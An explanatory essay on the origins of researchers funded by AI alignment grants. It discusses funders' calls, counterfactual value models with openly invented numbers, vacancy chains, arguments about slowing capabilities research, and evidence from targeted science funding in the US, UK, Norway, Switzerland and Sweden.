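# Where the researchers funded by AI alignment grants came from

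## What alignment grants pay for and whose time they draw on

Foundations, companies and governments give AI alignment grants to researchers who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment research is part of AI safety research, which aims more broadly to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Grant totals have grown quickly. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made $40 million of technical safety grants in 2024 and expected to pass $140 million in 2025, according to Mendel (2025), a grantmaker there, in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*. Each researcher who takes such a grant spends time on it that could have gone to a job making AI more powerful, a career in physics or another safety project.

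Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. The boundary between it and safety research is blurry. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as one of OpenAI's contributions to safety. The same method helped turn raw language models into products that people want to use. One person's work can also include both kinds of research. UVA Engineering reported that Forbes put Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, on a 2025 list for research on improving AI's reasoning and on developing the technology more responsibly. Anyone sorting Meng's papers into "safety" and "capabilities" would have to judge each paper separately, and two people might well disagree.

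### What the money buys

The survey of funders lists the inputs to safety research as staff, compute (the processing power used in experiments on AI models), equipment and office space. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes its £27 million Alignment Project as support for people, time, compute and collaboration. Only part of a grant therefore pays for anybody's time. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a funding call from December 2023, offered graduate students $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. For ordinary employees, the survey estimates as a rule of thumb that a researcher costs an organisation about twice their gross salary. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits.

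It helps to count effort in researcher-years (one person's full-time research for a year) rather than dollars, because the same sum can fund different amounts of research. OpenAI's $10 million call would have funded about 67 researcher-years if spent entirely on student fellowships, but 25 at $400,000 per researcher per year, the survey's estimate for a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

Some grants don't pay for anyone's time. Open Philanthropy, for example, has offered money just for research expenses, such as paid access to companies' models. These grants can still change what researchers work on. A doctoral student on a government stipend who gets free compute for a safety experiment may well drop another experiment to run it, redirecting months of work that the grant didn't pay for.

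Funders also differ in how they find researchers. In a targeted call, the funder sets the topic and invites applications; with an open grant, the applicant proposes the topic. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has instead considered only researchers nominated by experts because, as it explains in *Grantmaking*, it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Nomination presumably reaches fewer people outside the field than a public call does, since experts nominate people they have heard of.

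### Where the year would otherwise have gone

The source of a funded researcher's time is whatever they would have done without the grant. There are four possibilities, plus the case in which the researcher would have done the same work anyway. For example, a physicist at the end of a short-term university contract might win a one-year grant to study what goes on inside language models.

| What the physicist would have done without the grant | Source of the year |
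|---|---|
| Joined a company team that trains more powerful models | Capabilities research |
| Stayed in physics | Another field |
| Taken a job at a safety nonprofit, as already decided | Another safety project |
| Kept looking around, with no settled plan | A career not yet settled |
| Done the same study on somebody else's money | None (the null case) |

The physicists in all five rows have the same CV, so a tally of grantees by prior work, meaning the research a person did before the grant, would put them all under "physics". But the grant takes a year of work from physics only if the physicist would otherwise have stayed in the field. If the physicist had already decided to leave for a safety job at the nonprofit, the year comes out of the nonprofit's plans, and the source is safety research. Conversely, someone with several safety papers, an expiring contract and an offer from a capabilities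 team has safety as prior work and capabilities research as source.

Prior work is still evidence about the source, but its strength varies. It is probably a good guide for a tenured physicist, who could easily have continued in physics, and a poor one for a student about to graduate, because people often change direction at graduation.

The null case may not be rare, because safety funders often back the same organisations. In the survey's lists, both Redwood Research and FAR.AI received money from Open Philanthropy and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If one of these funders turned down a strong applicant, another might well fund them. In that case, a grant from the first funder frees up the second funder's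 money, and the grant's effect is whatever that money pays for instead.

A single grant can also combine several of these cases. Mendel describes how Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of compute for an experiment that was already running. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something more ambitious in formal software verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. They later founded a company, Theorem, and both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. The original experiment might have gone ahead in some form, so a little of the $1 million looks close to the null case, while the rest paid for a much larger plan. The anecdote doesn't show what Gross, Agrawal and anyone they hired would otherwise have done with their time.

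A university usually pays most of a professor's salary, so a research grant to a professor mostly pays for the time of graduate students and postdocs, the researchers on short contracts who have recently finished a doctorate. Suppose a professor with twenty years of papers on machine translation wins a safety grant and takes on a new doctoral student. The professor might give the project a few hours a week while the student works on it full time. Someone who saw only the professor's name on the grant might wrongly conclude that safety had gained a year of work at the expense of machine translation. Without the grant, the student could have worked on almost anything, but most likely on whichever topic the laboratory's other grants covered.

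OpenAI's student fellowship avoided some of this confusion because the student was the named recipient. OpenAI told applicants it hoped to pay the compute money directly to students rather than through their universities, so that the students would decide how to use it.

### Whom OpenAI and Open Philanthropy hoped to reach

OpenAI announced the Fast Grants on 14 December 2023, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They were part of its Superalignment project, which sought ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Besides the fellowships, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. It required no experience with alignment and said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". It promised a simple application and an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which would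 have suited people who were curious about alignment but not committed to it.

It favoured weak-to-strong generalization (whether a weak supervisor, such as a human, can train a much stronger model well), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (using AI to help people check the work of other AI). A machine-learning researcher could work on any of these with existing skills.

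The programme has ended. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) cited a New Yorker report that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team. The article also described a new OpenAI fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend, compute and mentorship.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was four times as large. The foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, in grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. It would pay for research expenses, single projects including salaries, new academic laboratories, and new or existing research organisations. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation asked people to have a low bar for sending one, partly to learn how much demand there was for this kind of money.

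The call covered 21 research areas. Most involved experiments on language models, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, testing whether it can hide dangerous behaviour, or reading its internal state. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for purely conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Projects had to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly apply to them. Although the foundation wanted newcomers, these conditions made it much easier to move into the work from mainstream machine learning than from fields such as philosophy or ecology.

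Open Philanthropy explicitly encouraged applications equally from experts and from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and it wrote a separate reading path for anyone new to technical safety. It added that many researchers had switched into safety research over the previous few years and produced impactful work there, but it did not say how many or what they had switched from. Its instructions said that people could ask for start-up money for a university laboratory even if they thought they might go into industry instead. Industry could mean a capabilities team, but AI companies also employ safety researchers.

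These are statements of aims. A call open to newcomers is also open to people who have worked on alignment for years, and the veterans have an obvious advantage in writing a convincing proposal. Only the list of winners could begin to show how the money was divided between the two groups.

### What is public about the recipients

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of its grantees, so they have to be identified individually from sources such as paper acknowledgements. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), for example, one author acknowledges support from both Stanford Data Science and an OpenAI Superalignment grant, but this doesn't show what the author would have worked on with only one of them. OpenAI should have a fair picture of its grantees' prior work, because it advised applicants to describe their background crisply, along with what they planned to do and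 why it mattered.

There seems to be no consolidated list of recipients for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call either, although the foundation keeps a public database of its past grants. For an earlier call on using deep learning systems to make progress on alignment, it named 23 recipients of a total of $15.7 million. One of them, Peter Clark, worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and nearly all the others were university faculty. If the list is complete, the average per recipient was about $680,000, enough to pay for several student-years.

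Each entry gives a name, an institution and a research direction, such as interpretability or "truthful and honest AI". The publication records of the 23 people listed would show what they had worked on before, but for most of them, students who are not on the list did the bulk of the work. The records also would not show who needed the grant to do safety research. The survey of funders names two of the 23, David Krueger and Samuel Bowman, among professors working on AI safety, but a professor can appear there because a grant drew them in or because they already worked on the subject.

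The most direct public claim about where funded researchers came from is a comment under Mendel's post by another Coefficient Giving grantmaker. The colleague credited Mendel with backing dozens of projects, and thought that many of the people behind them would not have taken up safety research without that support. If that is right, it rules out both the null case and a move from another safety project for those researchers. They could still have come from capabilities research, another field or an unsettled career. The colleague has some basis for the claim, since grantmakers there talk to applicants at length and Mendel spends most of the working week drawing out proposals and pitching research ideas to promising people. But the comment was written in support of a recruitment post that argued for the job's impact, and it doesn't count the researchers it describes. Applicants also have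 an incentive to tell a funder that the money will make a difference.

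## How the value of a grant depends on where the effort came from

Even if Mendel's colleague is right that many grantees would not otherwise have taken up safety research, the benefit to safety from each one depends on what they stopped doing and whether anyone else took over that work. A rough calculation of this benefit needs only five quantities.

### The value of one researcher-year

Let v be the worth of one year's work by an established safety researcher. A newcomer will often get less done, at least at first, so let q be the grantee's productivity relative to an established researcher. The grant then buys work worth qv.

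The grant also takes the grantee away from other work. A physicist who takes it gives up a year of physics research, worth o. But the physicist's laboratory may hire someone else, or colleagues may finish the experiments. The replacement rate r is the share of the abandoned work that others take up, so physics loses only (1 − r)o, and the grant is worth qv − (1 − r)o.

If the grantee leaves another safety project, the abandoned work was also worth v, so the grant is worth qv − (1 − r)v. If the grantee is equally good at both jobs, q is 1 and the grant is worth rv, the value of the abandoned work that other people take up. If nobody takes up any of it, the grant adds nothing, as in the null case.

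The sign changes when the grantee leaves capabilities research. Let h be the harm that one capabilities researcher-year does to safety, for example by leaving less time to solve alignment before AI systems become dangerous. The researcher's departure prevents (1 − r)h of harm, so the grant is worth qv + (1 − r)h. Replacement makes this grant less valuable because whoever fills the old post continues the harmful work, whereas it makes a grant to a physicist or a safety researcher more valuable.

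Students with no settled plan count like movers from another field. For them, o is the worth of whatever they would probably have done, and r is the share of it that someone else does in their place. (Placing a student in a safety job likewise adds little if the employer had an equally good second choice.)

These expressions give every safety project the same value, although a funder may move people because it thinks the new project is better. They also cover only one year, so they leave out most of what a newcomer adds by staying in the field for ten years.

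### Two calls compared

The numbers in this example are invented. The value of v is 1, h is 0.5 and o is 0.1, so a capabilities researcher undoes half of what a safety researcher achieves, and a year in another field is worth a tenth of a year in safety. The value of q is 0.9 for people from capabilities, 0.5 for people from other fields and 1 for people already in safety. Others take up 80% of the abandoned work in capabilities and 50% in other fields.

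| Source of the year | Formula | With the invented numbers | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | qv + (1 − r)h | 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Another field | qv − (1 − r)o | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Another safety project | qv − (1 − r)v | 1 − (1 − r) | r |

A year of effort from a capabilities researcher is worth 0.55 more than a year from a researcher in another field. Of that difference, 0.40 comes from the assumption that capabilities researchers already have nearly all the skills they need, and only 0.10 comes from the harm avoided.

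How other fields and other safety projects rank as sources of effort depends on how much of the abandoned safety work other people take up. For example, two funding calls might each pay for ten researcher-years. Call A draws one from capabilities, seven from other fields and two from other safety projects, while call B draws one from capabilities, one from other fields and eight from other safety projects.

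| Share of abandoned safety work that others take up | Worth of call A | Worth of call B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.35 | 2.25 |
| 45% | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 5.15 | 5.45 |

Eight of call A's ten researcher-years come from outside safety research, against two of call B's. At a replacement rate of 10%, A is worth nearly twice as much as B. Each extra ten percentage points of replacement add 0.2 to A's value and 0.8 to B's, so the two calls tie at 45%, where a year from safety is worth as much as a year from another field. Above that rate, B is worth more. A funder who knew the source of every researcher-year therefore still couldn't tell which call did more good without some idea of how often researchers were replaced at their old posts.

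This comparison doesn't depend on h, because both calls take one year from capabilities, but a different value of o could change it. For example, if the other field were vaccine research and a funder valued a year there as much as a year in safety, moving a year of work from that field to safety would have no net value in this calculation.

### Following a vacancy to its end

A safety nonprofit that loses someone to a grant may hire from a second nonprofit, which then has a vacancy too. Social scientists call this sequence a vacancy chain. The original study, White's *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), followed the vacancies rather than the people. When someone fills a vacancy, the vacancy moves to the post they left. White described these moves with Markov models, in which the chance of each next step depends only on where the vacancy is now.

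The value of a grant depends on how the vacancy chain ends. In the general labour market, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The propagation of vacancy chains and their impact on labor market dynamics*, a chain ends when an employer hires someone who was unemployed or who worked for a shrinking firm. *Vacancy chains in urban housing* (2022), a post on a market-design blog, describes housing chains as ending when someone from a different market, such as a renter, moves into the last home. The equivalent in safety research is a newcomer to the field taking the last empty post, though a chain can also end when an employer gives up on filling it.

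Suppose the second nonprofit hires a physicist. Everyone else in the chain was already doing safety research and still is, so the field has gained one physicist. On the invented numbers, that is worth 0.45, the same as giving the grant to the physicist directly. This is true even if the grantee was a veteran of the field, because the extra year of safety research comes from someone who would otherwise have spent it on physics. If the second nonprofit leaves its post empty instead, the field is no larger and the grant has added nothing.

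The comparison of calls A and B did not count the loss to the fields that the replacements leave. At a replacement rate of 50%, B was ahead by 0.30. If the rate is 50% because each post eventually goes to a newcomer from another field who is half as productive as an established researcher, each of those fields loses 0.05. This takes 0.40 off B's total and 0.10 off A's, leaving both at 5.05.

Looking only at the first employer can be badly misleading. In another example with invented numbers, an employer with an empty safety post has a 50% chance of hiring from another safety project, a 30% chance of hiring a newcomer and a 20% chance of leaving the post empty. Employers then fill 80% of their vacancies, and putting 80% into the formula would make B worth 7.85 and A 5.75. But a hire from another safety project moves the vacancy to that project. The chain of vacancies ends with a newcomer 30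 times for every 20 times it ends with an empty post, or in 60% of cases. A year from another safety project is therefore worth 60% of 0.45, or 0.27, which makes A worth 4.69 and B 3.61. Long chains also take time, because every employer along the way has to search for someone.

The Philadelphia Fed reports an estimate by the economists Michael Elsby, Axel Gottfries, Ryan Michaels and David Ratner that replacement hiring made up 45% of all hiring in their American data. That figure is the share of hires that fill vacated posts. It isn't an estimate of r, which depends on the share of vacated posts that employers fill, and its match with the tie between A and B is a coincidence. The economists explain that many firms prefer to replace people who quit because re-creating a position later, with its equipment and its place in the firm's routines, costs much more than hiring for one that exists.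 A safety nonprofit that still has the salary money and a working team has a similar reason to hire again, but a project that one person invented and ran alone may stop when that person leaves.

People who replace capabilities researchers also leave other work behind. If an AI company fills the grantee's old post with someone from a safety nonprofit, and the nonprofit doesn't hire a replacement, safety gains 0.9 from the grantee's new work and 0.1 from the reduced harm but loses 1 at the nonprofit. The grant then has no net value, even though it moved a capabilities researcher into safety.

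### How replaceable capabilities researchers are

The leading AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, Google lost a researcher but the industry did not. A safety grant takes the person out of the pool, so the relevant replacement rate is the whole industry's. If DeepMind replaced a grantee with someone from OpenAI, the vacancy would just move to OpenAI.

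The case for a high rate comes from career advice. *Replaceability*, an online reference entry, repeats an example from the writer Benjamin Todd: a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because someone else would have performed many of those operations. By the same reasoning, a researcher's departure from an AI company with a long queue of applicants would hardly matter.

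Todd's organisation, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, does not accept this for AI companies. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that someone who gets an offer is probably better at the work than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in a career decision. The first two points are good reasons to think r is below 1, but they don't show how far below. It could be 0.95 for a typical engineer and 0.3 for someone who leads a line of research.

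Recent hiring fits that kind of spread. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that companies place extraordinary value on a tiny number of people who can direct AI research, even as they race to automate more of it. It also notes that one major departure can prompt others, so a company that lost a senior researcher to a safety project might lose some of their colleagues too. However, most of the departures in the article are moves between companies.

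Replacing someone also takes time. Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI. In the comments under his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic suggested that his work on the method made no difference if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most science and engineering. By the same reasoning, a company that needs six months to replace someone loses six months of that person's work, even if the replacement is just as good.

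The company's loss also depends on what limits its progress. Most of the researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time needed to run machine-learning experiments as the main constraint. If they are right, colleagues can use the computing power that a departing researcher frees up, and little work is lost. But Forethought had asked them about a scenario in which AI speeds up research, and when labour is plentiful, something else is bound to become the bottleneck. A guest from Anthropic on the 80,000 Hours podcast named people and time as the main constraints, rather than data or compute.

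### The case for slowing capabilities research

The reasoning behind a positive h is older than today's AI companies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how quickly different technologies arrive and in what order. He concluded that they should try to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for example, it meant promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. *Differential progress*, another reference entry, says that Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

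A grant that moves someone from capabilities to safety slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work, while a grant to a physicist only speeds up safety work. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether those worried about AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. One of the eleven who replied argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact because the choice has both effects. In the formula, the researcher's year counts exactly double only if q is 1, h is as large as v and nobody replaces the researcher. With the invented numbers above, the reduced harm adds only about a tenth of a year.

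Another respondent explained why time matters so much. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and 10 years with it, and that somebody will cause a catastrophe 5 years after AGI arrives. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those 5 years, but they would need 10 years before AGI arrives to solve the other half. If AGI arrives in 8 years, they won't finish in time. On this view, the help that safety researchers would get from more capable systems doesn't make up for the years lost.

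Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputed the belief that nobody can slow a valuable technology. Human cloning has hardly advanced in any country, apparently without an explicit international agreement. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace's suggestions included persuading researchers to stop advancing AI and moving resources from dangerous research to other research. An alignment grant to a capabilities researcher does this on a small scale. Grace had no firm view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably". The examples show that delays of years are possible, but not that losing one researcher causes a delay, since these delays came from stigma, regulation and lack of interest across whole fields.

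AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. Carlsmith says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the argument about time still applies, because it matters how much time those systems have. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity.

### How much one departure changes

Two respondents to 80,000 Hours thought one person adds very little. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so another researcher would increase the number by 1/6,000. The same respondent said this did not apply to large actors such as funders, whose choices can affect many researchers.

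The fraction is tiny, but a safety researcher's contribution is also small, and h depends on how the two compare. As a rough calculation, suppose that 6,000 equally productive people produce all capabilities progress. Removing one researcher-year of their work then delays progress by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. If 600 people work on safety (an invented number), each gets an extra hour and a half, which adds up to a tenth of a researcher-year, so h is 0.1 when v is 1. More generally, if the only benefit of delay is extra time for safety research, h equals v times the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers.

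The calculation may also explain why the respondents disagree. The respondent who thought that moving a talented person counts double also believed that top researchers each account for a large amount of total progress. Someone ten times as productive as the average would have an h of 1 rather than 0.1. But if computing power is the main constraint, progress rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers, and h is lower for nearly everyone.

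Estimates of the effect of ChatGPT's release, a much bigger event, give a sense of scale. In the comments under Christiano's post, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano was willing to accept that figure if total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that holding back the release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money was three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment, because more of it would aim directly at AGI. With 600 safety researchers, a delay of one to four weeks would be worth roughly 12 to 46 researcher-years. But ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and few researchers have nearly as much influence over the pace of AI as the decision to release it had.

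Delay also does less good if competitors carry on. Carlsmith points out that when one developer drops out of a race, the others go on creating the risk, although the one that left can help somewhat by publishing safety research. In an invented example with two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Slowing down together is then far better than racing, but slowing down alone is worse because it makes the rival more likely to finish first. A grantee leaving one company affects the race much less than a country slowing down, but if that company was more careful than its rivals, the delay may still lose some of its benefit.

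### When capabilities work helps safety

Some respondents to 80,000 Hours thought h could be negative for certain kinds of work, so that moving a researcher away from it would be a loss for safety. One said a complete solution to alignment would include areas closely tied to capabilities. Another noted that more capable models make new alignment experiments possible and may help carry them out.

Slower progress now could also mean faster progress later. If the supply of computing power keeps growing while research pauses, developers may advance suddenly once research resumes, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. 80,000 Hours considers this a serious complication, but still advises people to generally avoid work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. Even Bostrom, in the passage that introduced differential technological development, counted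 superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Someone who accepts the principle must therefore still judge how dangerous AI is compared with the problems it might solve before deciding whether h is positive.

The type of work also matters a lot. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up dangerous AI the most, and that adapting finished models for particular uses matters less. One of its anonymous respondents worried mainly about work that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, and did not include most academic machine learning in that. If that is right, a professor who leaves a medical image recognition project to work on alignment has an h close to zero. The professor's year then counts much like a year from someone in another field, except that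 the professor already has most of the skills.

The same distinction applies inside companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith separates whether a company is harmful from whether one person's work there is. A member of a company's safety team who accepts an outside grant is leaving another safety project, even if the company as a whole speeds up capabilities.

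The capabilities researchers most likely to leave for a safety grant are presumably those who worry most about AI risk. Several of the anonymous respondents thought such people do good inside companies by speaking up about risks or supporting safety work. Their replacements may worry less. But two respondents warned that people at AI companies tend to drift towards thinking that the risks are small or alignment is easy, partly because of the people around them. The loss to safety when a worried researcher leaves therefore depends on how long they would have stayed worried.

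Capabilities researchers can still be a good source of grantees if h is negative. On the invented numbers, a year from capabilities is worth more than a year from another field as long as h is above −2.25. A lower h would mean that a capabilities researcher does more than twice as much for safety as a safety researcher. The threshold is so low because replacements take up 80% of the old work and because capabilities researchers start with a q of 0.9. If nobody replaced them, the threshold would be −0.45.

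## What targeted funding did to researchers' topics in other sciences

There seems to be no study of how often alignment grants change what researchers work on. In other sciences, researchers have compared the papers of people who received targeted grants with those of people who didn't. They mostly found small changes of topic, and they disagree about how much of the change the grants caused.

### The price of a small change of topic

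The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, runs targeted calls alongside open competitions. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used both to estimate what it takes to change a scientist's direction. If scientists could change topic freely, they would move to whichever competition paid better until the expected returns were equal. A lasting gap in expected funding therefore suggests that adapting to a call is hard. Targeted grants did pay more. In Myers's online appendix, their first-year costs were about 9% higher than those of open grants in the same research area, and about 22% higher when comparing grants to the same scientist.

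Myers also looked at who applied. About 140,000 scientists could have entered the calls, and each had, on average, about a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call. To measure how close each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, Myers used an algorithm that gives two texts a high score when both often use terms that are rare elsewhere. In one version of the model, increasing a call's closeness by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average, raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000. Increasing the money in the call by one standard deviation raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000.

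From these data, Myers estimated that it would take a fourfold rise in expected funding to compensate a scientist for moving one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could raise it by making more awards or larger ones.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. The appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a closely related next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, the monkey counterpart of HIV, would be an average next project, roughly one standard deviation further away. By Myers's estimate, the scientist would want about four times the expected funding to choose the immunodeficiency vaccine over the dengue vaccine. The abstract of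 a 2018 draft, reposted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The elasticity of science*, gave the amount needed as an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure.

The estimate may include more than the cost of learning a new topic. NIH staff told Myers that they design calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have avoided some of those topics because they looked unpromising or hard to publish, and would then want extra money even if the work was close to their own. The estimate may also include the cost of equipment, since a single piece of laboratory equipment in biomedicine often costs more than $100,000. Mathematicians and programmers can change topics without buying new laboratory equipment.

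### What recipients published during and after the grant

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, examined what British scientists published before, during and after a grant. They compared targeted grants, which they call thematic, with open grants in physics, engineering and bioscience. The sample had 10,475 grants from two research councils, 900 of them thematic. Madsen's dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), includes a manuscript of the study with detailed figures.

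Madsen and Nielsen used a map of science that sorts 20 million papers into 868 topics according to which papers cite each other. For every recipient they worked out what share of papers fell into each topic in each period. They then compared the periods with a measure called cosine similarity, which is 1 if the mix of topics is identical and 0 if the two periods have no topic in common. If p and q are a topic's shares in two periods, the formula is:

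similarity = Σpq / (√Σp² × √Σq²)

Suppose 60% of a scientist's earlier papers are on batteries and 40% on solar cells, and every paper from the grant is on solar cells. The similarity is 0.4 / √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.55.

The average similarity between papers published before a grant and papers produced under it was 0.57 for thematic grants and 0.66 for open ones. Thematic recipients therefore shifted their work more, but a score of 0.57 may involve little change. The solar-cell researcher in the invented example scored slightly lower without taking up any new topics.

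People who win thematic grants may differ from other scientists in ways that affect how often they change topic. Madsen and Nielsen therefore compared recipients of the two kinds of grant who looked alike before the grant, with similar publication and citation records, similar career stages, and similar amounts of money in the same discipline. This matching left 5,184 grants. The gap in similarity was 0.084, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.111, so it probably wasn't due to chance. The gap was 0.055 in an alternative statistical model.

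Most of the gap disappeared after the grant ended. The similarity between papers from before and after the grant was 0.74 for thematic recipients and 0.75 for open-grant recipients, and in the matched sample the difference was 0.021. Madsen and Nielsen concluded that both groups tend to return to their original interests when the funding ends.

The way they sorted papers could exaggerate this return. The "during" group contained only papers that recipients had reported as results of the grant, and the "after" group contained later papers unrelated to it. A scientist who kept working on an old project four days a week and spent the fifth on the grant would seem to leave the old topic and come back to it, because the old project's papers would not count as "during".

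The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared researchers in Norway and Switzerland who led targeted projects with those who led open ones. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* covers their publications from before, during and after the grant. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, as in Britain. But across all of a researcher's papers, RoRI found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt shifts in topic than open grants. Topics changed gradually under both kinds of funding.

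Early results from the same project seemed more favourable to targeted funding. A conference abstract, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, mentioned a close alignment between researchers' publications and the targeted funding they received. Both findings can hold if funders tend to choose people who already work on the topic, because those people's papers would match the call without any change of direction.

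Both comparisons leave out anyone without a grant, so neither study would detect a change in researchers' topics that targeted and open grants caused equally. RoRI also counted only publications, although some targeted programmes aim for patents or contracts with companies. Madsen and Nielsen required at least two papers in each period, which excluded people with hardly any earlier publications and people who stopped publishing after the grant.

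### The Swedish calls

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which spends about 600 million kronor ($63 million) a year, kept a record of everyone who applied to its targeted calls. Mancuso and Broström (2026) used these records in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* to compare grant winners, unsuccessful applicants and scientists who never applied. The figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023). The published article reports the same pattern.

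The foundation ran 21 such calls between 2011 and 2018, in natural science, engineering and medicine. It received 1,234 applications from 931 people, sent 611 of the applications to outside reviewers and funded 152. On average, it received about 59 applications per call and funded about seven.

#### How they measured topic similarity

Topic similarity is a score for how close a researcher's papers are to the text of a call. Mancuso and Broström calculated it with latent semantic analysis, which groups words that tend to appear in the same documents into topics. They ran it on the titles and abstracts of the researchers' papers, gave less weight to words that appear everywhere, and kept 200 topics. Unlike with a simple count of shared words, a paper that used "neural network" could score high against a call that used "deep learning", even if they shared few exact words.

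For each year from five years before the call to five years after, they scored how closely each researcher's papers matched the call, then averaged the scores over three-year windows. A researcher with one paper that closely matched the call and nine that didn't would still have a low average. Because the raw score has no natural unit, they expressed it in standard deviations.

#### How they built the comparison

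For each call, Mancuso and Broström identified scientists in Sweden who were publishing in the same subject categories at the time. The median call had 6,123 potential applicants, including those who applied. They matched applicants with non-applicants who had similar publication records, seniority and other characteristics, and whose research had been about as close to the call's topic in each of the previous five years.

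Matched groups can still differ, and whole fields can drift towards a fashionable topic whether or not there is a funding call. Mancuso and Broström therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. The numbers below are invented.

| | Similarity before the call | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Matched non-applicants | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
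| Difference | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Applicants started 0.05 closer to the call, and subtracting each group's starting point removes that advantage. Non-applicants moved 0.08 closer, and the method assumes that applicants would have moved the same distance if they had not applied, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Subtracting that 0.08 from the applicants' movement leaves an estimated effect of 0.12. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what applicants would have done without applying, but the two groups should at least have been moving at the same rate before the call. Mancuso and Broström tested this and found no sign of a difference.

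#### What they found

Applicants moved towards the call's topic by 0.123 standard deviations more than comparable non-applicants. For rejected applicants alone, the difference was 0.116. Both results were statistically significant. If similarity scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would take a researcher from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Winners did not move further than rejected applicants. The estimated difference was −0.016, meaning that rejected applicants moved slightly further, but this is well within the range of chance. With a standard error of 0.03, winning is unlikely to have added more than about 0.05. The foundation's money seems to have had little effect on which topics the lead researchers published on.

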